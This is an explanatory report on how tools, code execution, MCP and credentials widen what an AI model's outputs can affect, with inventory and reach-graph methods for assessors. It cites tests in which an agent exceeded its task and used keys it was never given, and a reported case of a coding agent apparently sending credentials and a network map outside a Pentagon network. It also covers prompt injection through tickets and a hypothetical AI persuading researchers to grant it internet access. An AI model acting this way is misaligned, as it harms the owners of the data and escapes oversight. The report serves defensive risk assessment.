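# Capability and coupling in AI risk: how tools, code execution and credentials extend what a model's outputs can affect

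## How a model's output becomes an effect in the world

A language model takes in text or other data, such as images, and produces more of it. Its output has no effect on the world until a person reads it and acts, or a computer runs it as code. The harm an AI system can do therefore depends on both what the model can do and what its outputs connect to.

Capability means what a model could do under good conditions, regardless of what it can currently access. Coupling means the connections through which its outputs cause effects, together with the authority, speed and reversibility of those effects. The same model can answer questions in a chat window at one company and issue payments at another, and an assessor who has studied only the first deployment knows little about the second. Whether coupling deserves as much weight as capability is an open question, and it is hard to pose properly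 without knowing how a model's text leads to a payment or a deleted file.

A model that can only chat can still affect the world through the person who reads its output. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the usual pattern, in which a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is slow, but the user may notice that a step is a mistake. Tools make it possible for the model to carry out the steps without the user.

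### One tool call, step by step

A tool is a function that a model can call through surrounding software to read, compute or change something. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in *How tool use works*. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs, and the model generates requests for them but "never runs anything on its own". Other companies' systems work in broadly the same way.

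In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. The developer has given the model two tools, one that looks up the user's location and one that looks up the weather.

The model first outputs a structured request that names the location tool. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the request also includes an identifier that will later match the result to it. If a tool needs inputs, the request contains arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The request is text, and it has no effect outside the model until the developer's program acts on it.

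Next, the program parses the response. It finds a flag showing that the model stopped to use a tool, and it extracts the tool's name and arguments.

If the operation touches a system that restricts access, the program then attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that makes another system accept a request as coming from an authorised party. On the web this is often a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. In an example from Arcade, a software vendor, every request carries the individual user's token, so the agent acts as that user. The model need never receive the token, since Anthropic's design gives it only the tool's description and the result. The receiving system has no information about the model, and it accepts a request with a valid token whether a person wrote the request carefully or a model produced it by mistake.

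The receiving system then executes the operation. This is when a database record changes or an email is sent. In the weather example, the operation is only a lookup, and the answer is San Francisco.

The program then sends the result back to the model as new input. The model generates a second request, for the weather in San Francisco, and the program runs that too. The result is 59°F and mostly cloudy, which the model uses to write a sentence for the user.

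An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, calling tools, taking in the results and producing the next step. The developer's program continues the loop as long as the model's responses end in a tool request. Because each result becomes input to the model, whoever controls the content of a result has some influence over what the model requests next. The operator of a weather service has this influence, and so, more worryingly, does a stranger who wrote a web page the model reads.

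The natural place for a check, such as a spending limit or a pop-up that asks the user to confirm, is between the model's request and its execution. But a developer can only put one there if their own program executes the request. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one form of code execution, on its own servers. A single request from the application can then set off several searches or program runs, which have usually finished by the time the application receives anything.

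### What APIs, code execution and browsers add

An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that one system offers to other programs. A tool that gives a model access to a single API operation is the easiest kind of connection to reason about, because it has few possible effects. For example, even a much more capable model could not use a weather tool to send an email.

Code execution lets a model do whatever programs can do on the machine that runs them, using the files, network connections and stored credentials available there, rather than only choose from a short list of actions. The same program could therefore do very different damage depending on where it runs. Anthropic, for example, offers a code-execution tool that runs on Anthropic's servers and a shell tool whose commands the developer's application carries out.

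A browser gives a model access to systems that have no API. The model may be able to do anything a person can do by clicking through a website, including filling in forms and placing orders. If the browser holds a user's logged-in sessions, the model can act with that user's credentials without anyone attaching them to a particular request. Browsing also exposes the model to a lot of text written by people the developer doesn't know.

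### The Model Context Protocol and the credentials behind it

Developers used to write a separate connector for each service they wanted a model to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, offers a common message format for these connections. Once a service's operator sets up an MCP server for it, any application with an MCP client can list that server's tools and call them.

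*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, traces a request through a travel assistant. The user types a short prompt into an application, which passes it to the model. The model writes a structured request, the client translates it into a protocol message, and the server matches the message to a registered tool. The result comes back by the same route. That one prompt can trigger lookups of the user's location, the local time, the nearest international airport, visa rules and flights.

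A tool call is a simple message. The sample call in Model Context Protocol (2026), a walk-through of the protocol's July 2026 version, consists mainly of the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and the argument `{"q":"otters"}`. That version dropped the session that used to tie a client to one server, so each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it. When one call depends on another, the model passes information from the first to the second. For example, a tool that creates a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the model includes it when calling the tool that adds an item. The method and tool name also appear in the request's header, so a security team can add a check at a gateway that blocks or allows an operation without reading the message body.

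MCP adds to coupling mostly by making it less work to connect models to tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the protocol's finished version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software libraries. Downloads don't measure deployment, and the partner quotations in the announcement are promotional. Still, a Microsoft vice president writes there of going from dozens of integrations to thousands, and growth in that direction is believable.

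The protocol lets a server answer a call with a question for the user, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. But the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically, and its rule that a human "should" be able to deny a call is a recommendation, not a requirement. According to the protocol's own documentation, as quoted by the NSA, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The NSA adds that a server the user has already approved can often change its behaviour, or the data it touches, without triggering a new approval. An assessor who knows that a system uses MCP can therefore infer that connections are easy to add, but not whether anyone can stop a request before it takes effect.

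How much a call can do depends heavily on the credential. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The user grants the tools blanket access to act on their behalf, and the tools may then read and write across all of the user's repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could copy sensitive material from a private repository and publish it in a public one. This would not require great capability, and a token that covered only one repository would prevent it.

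The NSA also notes that authorisation in MCP is optional and that the core specification sets no binding rules for expiring or revoking tokens, so someone could reuse a stolen one. It made these points in May 2026, two months before the finished version of the specification came out. That version requires clients to check which authorisation server a response came from, and it ties a client's credentials to the server that issued them. These changes make it harder to trick a client into handing its credentials to the wrong party, but they do not narrow blanket access that the user has already granted.

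### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

A model can do more once it is connected to the internet, even if the model itself is unchanged, but it is unclear in ordinary usage whether its capability has increased. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2024 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Their definitions depend on a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access.

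- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it is.

Their examples show how the three come apart:

| Situation | Behaviour | Absolute | Contextual | Reachable |
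|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model in cold storage, not running | Chatting | Yes | No | No |
| A model that could use a browser but has no internet access | Browsing the web | Yes | No | Only if it could obtain access |
| A model that cannot add six-digit numbers but has a browser | Adding two six-digit numbers | Yes | No | Yes, through a calculator website |

Let *A* be the set of affordances a system has now, *C(A)* its contextual capabilities, *R(A)* its reachable capabilities and *K* its absolute capabilities. Then *C(A)* ⊆ *R(A)* ⊆ *K*. Connecting the system to the internet adds one element to *A*. *C(A)* grows because the system can now browse. Unless the system could already have obtained internet access by itself, *R(A)* also grows, because it can now reach calculators, accounts and other services through web pages. *K* stays the same because its definition already covers every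 possible set of affordances, including those with internet access.

While a model trains on a fixed body of text, only the training process uses its outputs, so its contextual capabilities stay very small even though its absolute capabilities may grow greatly.

The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is less clear than the notation suggests. A calculator website is arguably already available to any model with a browser, which would make addition a contextual capability. The classification depends on how many intermediate steps still count as "right now", and Sharkey and colleagues give no rule for this. It is usually safer for an assessor to work with the larger set, the reachable capabilities.

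A more serious complication is that a tool normally comes with a prompt that teaches the model how to use it, and Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system, alongside the model. In their example, a model with no offensive hacking skill of its own may acquire it from a system prompt that contains the documentation for hacking software. Access to a tool therefore leaves absolute capabilities unchanged, but the instructions that come with it may change them. Training further blurs the distinction between access and capability. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own published tool formats, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than a custom equivalent. In practice, adding a tool often changes both access and capability a little.

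A system's abilities can also increase its access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are large if it can persuade the researchers to grant it internet access. None of the three terms covers propensity, which is what a system tends to do in use. A chatbot that normally refuses a harmful request but complies after a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusal) had the capability from the start.

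### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

"Affordance" is still a coarse word, since access to a database might mean reading one table or deleting all of them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, divide it more finely in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or stop an AI system. They focus on factors outside the model because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would lead to such a situation, or at what level.

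The deployment context is the combination of a use and an environment. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and a system inside a weapons-targeting process are both military deployments, but only the targeting system is high-stakes. Affordances, which have the same meaning as in the earlier paper, include the infrastructure to send and receive email and the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials. Stix and colleagues single out the latter because a system could use it to allocate itself resources or raise its own privileges. Permissions are the authorisations to use an affordance in a certain way. A system may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. It may also have permission to post but no connection to the site, in which case it can't use the permission until somebody adds the connection.

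This division is useful because each part has a different remedy. An operator can remove an affordance, narrow a permission, or decline to use the system in that setting. In the GitHub case, the affordance was reasonable but the permission was far too broad. The division is less clear for code execution. Stix and colleagues note that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, and the permissions that matter then are those of the machine account running the code, regardless of the tool's description.

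*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists tool use, along with scale, autonomy and oversight, among the variables that affect a deployment's risk and that a developer could adjust in response to evaluation results. It counts web browsing, telephone calls, code execution, robotic hardware, API calls and persistent memory as tool use.

This report uses "coupling" as an umbrella term for what these papers call affordances, access, permissions and tool use, and what others call action space. It is broader than "tight coupling", which the sociologist Charles Perrow used in his 1984 work on accidents to describe systems whose parts affect one another so fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Stix and colleagues cite Perrow when they say that high complexity and limited time to respond make a malfunction more likely to cascade.

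A system can have a lot of coupling in the broad sense but very little tightness. For example, an assistant might be able to read ten million archived files and write to anyone, while each message it sends waits a day for a clerk's approval. A program whose only permission is to open and close one valve in a chemical plant has much less coupling in the broad sense, but the plant might leave its operators only seconds to react to what the program does.

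## Listing what a system is connected to

An assessment of coupling starts with a list of the system's connections. The easiest source is the documentation of the system's tools, but it leaves a lot out. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to the agent. Developers have to specify the tools for the agent to work, but they can leave what else is on the machine and what its accounts may do undocumented, and often do.

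Suppose an online shop with 10,000 customers runs a refund assistant. Its developers would say that the assistant reads support tickets, looks up customer records, sends email, issues refunds of up to $200, and runs code to calculate refunds in complicated cases. The assistant looks up records with a single key that works for all customers, and it runs code on a machine with internet access. The developers' description leaves out a deployment token on that machine, which an engineer once used to release new versions of the shop's software and then forgot. The token can delete both the production database, which holds the shop's live data, and its backups.

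### Where to look

An assessor can work outwards from the tools:

1. List the tools, using the configuration that the developer's program actually sends to the model. If the system uses MCP, ask each server for its current tools, because a server can often change its behaviour after the user has approved it.
2. Find the credential behind each tool, and check what it allows with the system that issued it. The refund assistant's lookup tool returns one record per call, but its key would open any of the 10,000.
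3. Trace the network routes from the machine, both to the internet and to other systems inside the company. Some internal services accept any request that comes from inside the network.
4. Search the files and environment variables on the machine where the tools run. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep keys in them. Logs belong in the search too. Goel gives the example of a deployment tool that fails and writes API keys into its error log.
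5. Check what the system stores and later reads back. A note that it saves while handling one ticket could carry a mistake, or a planted instruction, into the next.
6. Note any other agents it can instruct or take instructions from, along with their credentials.
7. Name the people who act on its output. A clerk who approves every refund that an assistant recommends gives the recommendation almost the force of a payment.

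The people a system communicates with are easy to forget because they don't appear in any configuration file. The refund assistant's emails come from the shop's own address, so many customers will follow the instructions in them.

### What to record for each connection

The obvious thing to record about each connection is whether it can read or write. However, a tool that only fetches web pages can also leak information, because the address it requests can carry data to an outside website. An assessor can therefore rarely treat an internet connection as read-only.

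The next entry is whose authority the connection uses. Goel describes an assistant that uses a company's credentials to serve developers across the company. An employee without permission to read a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch it. If the assistant used the employee's authority instead, the request would fail.

Limits on amount and rate are worth recording only alongside where they are enforced. In the invented shop, the payment company enforces the $200 cap, so the cap holds however the request is made. If the developers had put the cap in the tool's own code, a program running on the same machine might have been able to change or bypass it. Required human approval is also a limit, and it depends on how the system is configured. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's tools don't determine its autonomy, and that developers can configure a coding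 agent such as Claude Code to take many steps from a single prompt.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on something outside the connection. Deleting a database is reversible if there is a recent backup and the credential used to delete the database cannot also delete the backup.

Finally, somebody must be able to revoke the access, and the inventory should name them. ISI Defense's *Security Advisory*, a vendor document but sensible on this point, recommends that before adopting an agent, an organisation decide who owns it and how to disable it.

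For the invented refund assistant, the result looks like this:

| Connection | Read or write | Authority used | Limits on amount and rate | Reversible? | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Read | Help-desk service account | None | A disclosure is not | Support manager |
| Customer records | Read | One key valid for all 10,000 customers | One record per call, any number of calls | A disclosure is not | Database administrator |
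| Email | Write | The shop's own address | None | No | IT administrator |
| Customers who act on the emails | Write, through a person | The customers' trust in the shop | None | Depends on what they do | IT administrator, by stopping the email |
| Refunds | Write | The shop's payment account | $200 per refund, any number of refunds | Partly, if the customer returns the money | Finance manager |
| Code execution | Read and write | The machine's own account | Whatever the machine allows | Depends on the command | Lead engineer |
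| Internet access from the machine | Read and write | None needed for public sites | None | Not once data has left | Lead engineer |
| Deployment token in a file | Write, including deletion | The shop's deployment system | None | No, because it covers the backups | Lead engineer, who doesn't know it exists |

The assistant keeps no memory between tickets and works with no other agents. The inventory should record both facts, since a missing row could also mean that nobody checked.

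### Perception, reasoning and action

The list for a real system may have hundreds of rows, so an assessor has to decide which ones deserve the most time. NIST, the US standards agency, and its AI centre CAISI asked about 140 experts at a workshop how to classify tools. Participants suggested sorting tools by the actions they enable, by their access (including whether someone can configure them to write data), or by risk.

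Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, builds on CAISI's taxonomy to classify 177,436 public MCP tools as perception, reasoning or action tools. Perception tools access and read data. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and include calculators, planners and memory. Action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

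A separate label records how constrained the environment is. A narrow-purpose tool gives access to one constrained environment, such as a particular API. A general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. Stein's examples cover all the combinations:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for event tickets | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency |
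| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit the accessibility of any website | Use a computer through mouse clicks |

In the invented shop, the ticket and customer-record tools are narrow perception tools, the email and refund tools are narrow action tools, and code execution is a general-purpose action tool. The deployment token doesn't fit in the table because it isn't a tool.

Perception tools are less safe than they look, because they let in text that can steer how the system uses its other tools. Anyone can send the refund assistant such text by filing a ticket. Stein notes that an agent can only act on manipulative instructions if it has tools to act. An assessor should therefore look at pairs of rows, checking who can write what the system reads and what the system can then do.

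The third label, stakes, is the least useful for assessing a single system. Stein uses a language model to match each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation. O\*NET includes workers' ratings of how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Each tool gets its occupation's score, from 0 to 100. Scores below 50 count as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Software testing is rated low, website building medium and financial trading high.

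This is a reasonable way to rank a huge number of tools whose credentials outsiders can't see. But the score describes an occupation, so it doesn't change with the access a tool has in a particular deployment. A shell would get the same score on a student's laptop as on the shop's machine with its deployment token. Someone who can inspect the credentials should replace the score with the worst outcome those credentials allow.

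The labels also differ in how reliably people can apply them. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools, and they agreed with the language model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time. Six experts each checked generality for 100 servers and agreed 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.7 for the first choice but only 0.3 for generality. Stein also gives every tool on a server the same generality label, which is a problem if a server offers both a file lookup and a shell. In a single assessment, labelling each tool separately and writing down the reason is better.

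### Why a shell or a browser defeats a list of actions

An inventory can list the actions a model can take with a narrow tool, such as one that issues refunds, but it can't list everything a model might do with a browser or with a shell, which runs whatever commands the model writes.

A general-purpose tool also makes other rows of the inventory misleading. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or through code execution with the right API tokens. Removing the Drive tool would shorten the list of actions, but ChatGPT could still reach the same files by either of the other routes. The refund assistant's named actions don't include "delete the production database", but a short program could use the token to do it.

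The entry for a shell should describe the account it runs under, the files that account can read or change, the network addresses it can reach, and any credentials it could obtain. The entry for a browser should cover the sites where it is logged in and whether it can open others.

Goel tested whether an agent would use a general-purpose tool when a narrower one would do. The agent, a minimal one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. In a scenario that needed only the file tools, the agent without any safeguards went beyond the task in four of ten runs, which Goel attributes to agents often using more powerful tools than necessary. Ten runs of one constructed scenario can't establish how often this happens in real deployments, but they are enough to reject the assumption that an agent won't use a shell it doesn't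 need.

Listing a system's connections is manageable because most systems have only a few general-purpose tools. The assessor can give each narrow tool one line and spend most of the time on the general-purpose ones, such as the shell and the browser.

### Singapore's risk register

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue against organising the work around tools. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They observe that several competing tools do the same web search, while a single GitHub server can both read proposed changes and commit code. Rules for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date.

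The framework instead covers what a system can do with the tools and resources it has, such as executing code, making business transactions or sending official communications. Khoo and colleagues call these "capabilities", though they are closer to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities than to what a model could do in principle. The framework also covers each agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory) and the design of the whole system, including access controls and monitoring.

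All of this feeds into a risk register, an organisation's reference list of what could go wrong. Each risk must have three parts: the element of the system where it originates (a component, design feature or capability), a failure mode (a failure of the agent itself, manipulation from outside, or a malfunctioning tool or resource), and a resulting hazard, such as a data breach or a disrupted service. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. The element is the capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazards concern the application and its infrastructure.

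A register entry for the invented shop might be "a ticket contains instructions that make the assistant email one customer's record to another". The element is again file and data management, the failure mode is external manipulation, and the hazard is a data breach. The inventory lists everything this risk depends on (the tickets, the key for all customers and the unrestricted email), but the risk itself is described in the register, along with recommended controls.

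The register is less useful for finding a particular connection. Khoo and colleagues consider systems with more capabilities inherently riskier, but the refund assistant can execute code and make business transactions with or without the forgotten token. A reviewer could assess every capability correctly and produce the same register in both cases. The framework covers the token under roles and access controls, but only once somebody has found it. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This is a good way to discard implausible combinations, but no published case will include a file on the shop's machine. It makes sense to complete the inventory first and derive the register from it.

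### How inventories go wrong

Inherited authority is a common reason for gaps in a list of a system's connections. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and operating-system privileges that every tool inherits from the environment it runs in. Nobody decides to give the agent this authority, so an assessor has no record of such a decision to look up.

An agent may also be able to use authority held outside its own machine. In another of Goel's scenarios, a development agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with few privileges of its own. The agent can start a pipeline, an automated process that tests and releases software, and the pipeline runs with production credentials. The agent can therefore write a script and have the pipeline run it with those credentials, which an inventory of the container alone would not show. If a system can trigger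 another process, the inventory needs to include that process's credentials as well.

Keys in environment variables and configuration files are a more mundane problem. Usually someone put them there for a legitimate reason, as with the shop's deployment token, and they remain after the work is done. Any shell command can read the environment variables passed to it. In Goel's scenario for this problem, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards. The scenarios were designed to bring out such failures, so the result mainly shows that an agent can find and use a key that nobody gave it. In the inventory, a key on the machine should count as access the system has, even if no tool refers to it.

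Employees also make connections that nobody has reviewed. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that agents with access to a user's computer, files and online services are becoming popular with developers and IT workers. One of them, the open-source agent OpenClaw, runs on the user's computer and spread rapidly after its release in November 2025. An employee can install such an agent in an afternoon, and it then acts using the employee's access.

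On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in Wired, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected a Defense Department system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Constantin's summary, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026), the agent ran there for two months. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds sensitive but unclassified information. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which has heavy security but connects to the internet.

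The contractor reportedly gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also needed internet access for its work, and it appears to have used that access to send credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

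Accenture rejects the allegations, which come from unnamed sources. A spokesperson told Wired that they "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who had investigated or, according to IBTimes UK, whether its denial covers the connection itself. The Defense Department does not comment on the status of its networks. TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* describes the credential leak as confirmed, but it relies on the same Wired report as the other two accounts, which say only that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials.

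If the report is accurate, the model needed no unusual ability. The contractor supplied an administrator's login and a route to the internet, and the agent did ordinary programming work. An inventory of approved AI systems would have missed the connection, especially since TechRadar says the department had barred its staff from using Claude. The department could have revoked the contractor's login, but it had no control over a personal Claude account.

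An assessor is more likely to find such connections by also working backwards from the systems worth protecting. For each one, the assessor lists every credential that can read or change it, then finds out who or what uses each credential. In the invented shop, the assessor would ask which credentials can delete the production database. The deployment system's records would list the forgotten token, even if nobody remembered which machine it was on.

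## Calculating how far the connections reach

An inventory lists each connection separately, but the worst outcomes often come from using several in sequence. In the invented shop, code execution and the forgotten deployment token are separate rows. To delete the production database, the refund assistant would have to run code that reads the token and then present it to the deployment system. If the assessor turns the inventory into a graph, a short program can find every such combination, even across hundreds of rows.

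### The reach graph

A reach graph is a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Its nodes are identities (the assistant, or the account a program runs under), credentials, and resources such as files and databases. Four kinds of edge are enough for most systems. An identity *holds* a credential or an account. A credential or identity *can read* or *can change* a resource, and it *can obtain* another credential or identity.

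The inventory directly supplies most edges of the first three kinds, but the assessor has to work out the "can obtain" edges. An account may be able to read a file that contains a key, reset another account's password, or issue new tokens. An agent that controls what a more privileged process runs, as with the pipeline in Goel's scenario, in effect obtains that process's credentials without seeing them.

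The refund assistant's graph, with its invented numbers, looks like this:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Holds | Help-desk account, customer-record key, email account, payment account, the machine's own account |
| Help-desk account | Can read | Support tickets |
| Customer-record key | Can read | 10,000 customer records |
| Email account | Can change | Anyone's inbox, by sending a message |
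| Payment account | Can change | The shop's balance, by up to $200 per refund |
| Machine's own account | Can read and change | Files on the machine, public websites |
| Machine's own account | Can obtain | Deployment token, from a file |
| Deployment token | Can change | Production database and backups, by deleting them |

A system's direct reach is every resource it can read or change with the credentials and identities it now holds. Its effective reach also includes every resource it could read or change by using that access to gain more. To calculate effective reach, let *H*₀ be the set of credentials and identities the system holds at the start. Add every credential and identity the system can obtain by using a member of *H*₀, and call the larger set *H*₁. Do the same to *H*₁, and continue until a round adds nothing. Effective reach is every resource the system can read or change with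 a member of the final set. Every round except the last adds at least one credential or identity, so the calculation always ends if the graph is finite.

For the refund assistant, direct reach includes the tickets, the outgoing email, the refunds, the machine's files and all 10,000 customer records. A typical ticket needs one record, so the assistant can read 10,000 times as many as the task requires. The first round adds the deployment token, which brings in the production database and its backups. The second round adds nothing. The token can delete the database but can't read it, so any further credentials stored there stay out of reach. (The example assumes that the token can no longer release new software. If it could, another round would be necessary, because the shop's software runs with credentials of its own.)

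Some edges are uncertain because they depend on a person's decision. For example, the assistant could email the lead engineer to ask for more access, and the engineer might agree. An assessor can calculate effective reach with and without these edges to see how much the limit on the assistant's reach depends on people refusing.

Direct and effective reach resemble the contextual and reachable capabilities that Sharkey and colleagues define, except that they are sets of resources rather than behaviours. A behaviour requires both access and skill. A model that couldn't write a working shell command would still have the production database in its effective reach, but deleting the database would not be among its reachable capabilities. Effective reach is therefore an upper limit on what the system could affect, if the graph has no missing edges. The assessor can calculate it before testing the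 model, and it stays valid when the developer replaces the model with a better one.

The calculation becomes outdated when somebody adds a connection, because a new edge that looks harmless by itself may complete a path to something valuable. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, and recalculating the graph is an easy first step in such an audit.

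### Why no method works for every system

The calculation above requires the assessor to know all the nodes in advance, but real systems create accounts, issue tokens and change their own permission rules while they run. This makes it much harder to determine whether an identity could ever acquire a given right, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. A cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The system also has a set of commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs operations that can add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a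 file and then give Joe the right to read it. The system is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. The symbol in each position is represented by a right that the subject there has to itself, as is the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore tell whether any Turing machine reaches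 its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* identifies two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. It also separates six versions of the safety question that people had tended to treat as one. An assessor usually wants to answer the most specific version, which is whether a particular subject could gain a right it initially lacks to a particular object, such as whether the refund assistant could ever gain the right to delete the production database. The paper shows that this version is undecidable too.

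This sounds worse for an assessor than it is. The theorem rules out one method that works for all systems, and Harrison and colleagues point out that a proof of safety for an individual system may still be possible. Restrictions on the commands can also make the question decidable for a whole class of systems:

| Rules for changing permissions | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
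| Nothing is ever removed, and each command checks up to two conditions | No |
| Nothing is ever removed, and each command checks one condition | Yes |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Graham–Denning scheme | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size |
| Take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

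Some of these restrictions are too severe to be useful. Harrison and colleagues concede that systems with one operation per command are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

The take-grant model is closer to a reach graph. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a graph whose edges carry rights, including two called take and grant. If *x* has the take right over *y*, and *y* has some right to *z*, *x* can acquire that right. If *x* has the grant right over *y*, *x* can pass its own rights to *y*. Subjects can also give up rights and create any number of new nodes. An algorithm can still decide whether *x* could ever acquire a given right to *z*.

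Bishop also covers theft, in which someone acquires a right that none of its original holders gave away. A thief can do this if they can gain the take right over something that already has the right they want. The shop's forgotten token fits this description well. No engineer granted the assistant permission to delete the database, but the assistant can read a file containing the token that allows it.

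The take-grant calculation is fast because its rules are fixed. The model can't express, for example, a company's rule that a manager must approve before one employee passes access to another. The Graham–Denning scheme, in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it, covers more of ordinary computing. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) gave an algorithm for deciding safety in this scheme and called it a myth that safety is undecidable in such owner-controlled systems.

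They also corrected a suggestion by Harrison and colleagues to delete trusted subjects from the table before testing for safety. Harrison and colleagues reasoned that these subjects wouldn't misuse their rights, but an attacker can use a trusted subject as an intermediary without that subject initiating any action. A reach graph should therefore include the release pipeline and the lead engineer, however much the company trusts them.

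The reach graph avoids undecidability because it has a fixed set of nodes and nothing in it ever disappears. Leaving out removals is usually cautious, because the graph may show a path that someone has since closed. Block lists are an exception, because removing an entry opens access, so permission to edit one should get a "can obtain" edge. Leaving out creation is riskier, because a credential that can create accounts or write permission rules may lead to access that the graph doesn't show. It is sensible to assume that such a credential already holds everything its issuer could grant it.

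Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a newer undecidability claim in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They argue that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt an action outside its permissions. Their proof uses an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and delete everything if the machine halts. Their conclusion that risk can't be quantified beforehand is too strong, because an upper limit can be set on the damage without predicting the agent's behaviour. It may be impossible to predict whether an agent will try to delete a database, but the attempt will fail if no credential in the agent's effective reach can delete it.

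### Attack graphs and the conditions on each step

A "can obtain" edge records that a step looks possible given the permissions. Security engineers have a stricter tool, the attack graph, which represents the ways an intruder could move through a network in several steps. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites work from 2002 by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik and by Sheyner and colleagues as early examples. For every edge in these models, an analyst has to state explicitly what must be true before the step and what becomes true after it.

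The refund assistant's path to the database would have two such steps:

| Step | What must be true before | What is true after |
|---|---|---|
| Read the token | The assistant can run code, and the machine's account can read the token's file | The assistant has the token |
| Delete the database and backups | The assistant has the token, the token hasn't expired, the machine can connect to the deployment system, and that system asks for no further approval | The database and backups are gone |

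Writing out the conditions can show that a path doesn't work. If the deployment system accepted connections only from the engineers' office, the reach graph might still show the path, but the second step would fail. The conditions also show the assessor where to block the path. The shop could revoke the token or require an engineer to confirm each deletion.

The disadvantage is that someone has to establish every condition for every step and keep the results up to date. In a large system, it makes sense to draw the reach graph first, use it to find the paths that end at something valuable, and check the full conditions only for those paths. An assessor who finds no conditions that block a path should treat it as open.

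### Parisel's measure of distance

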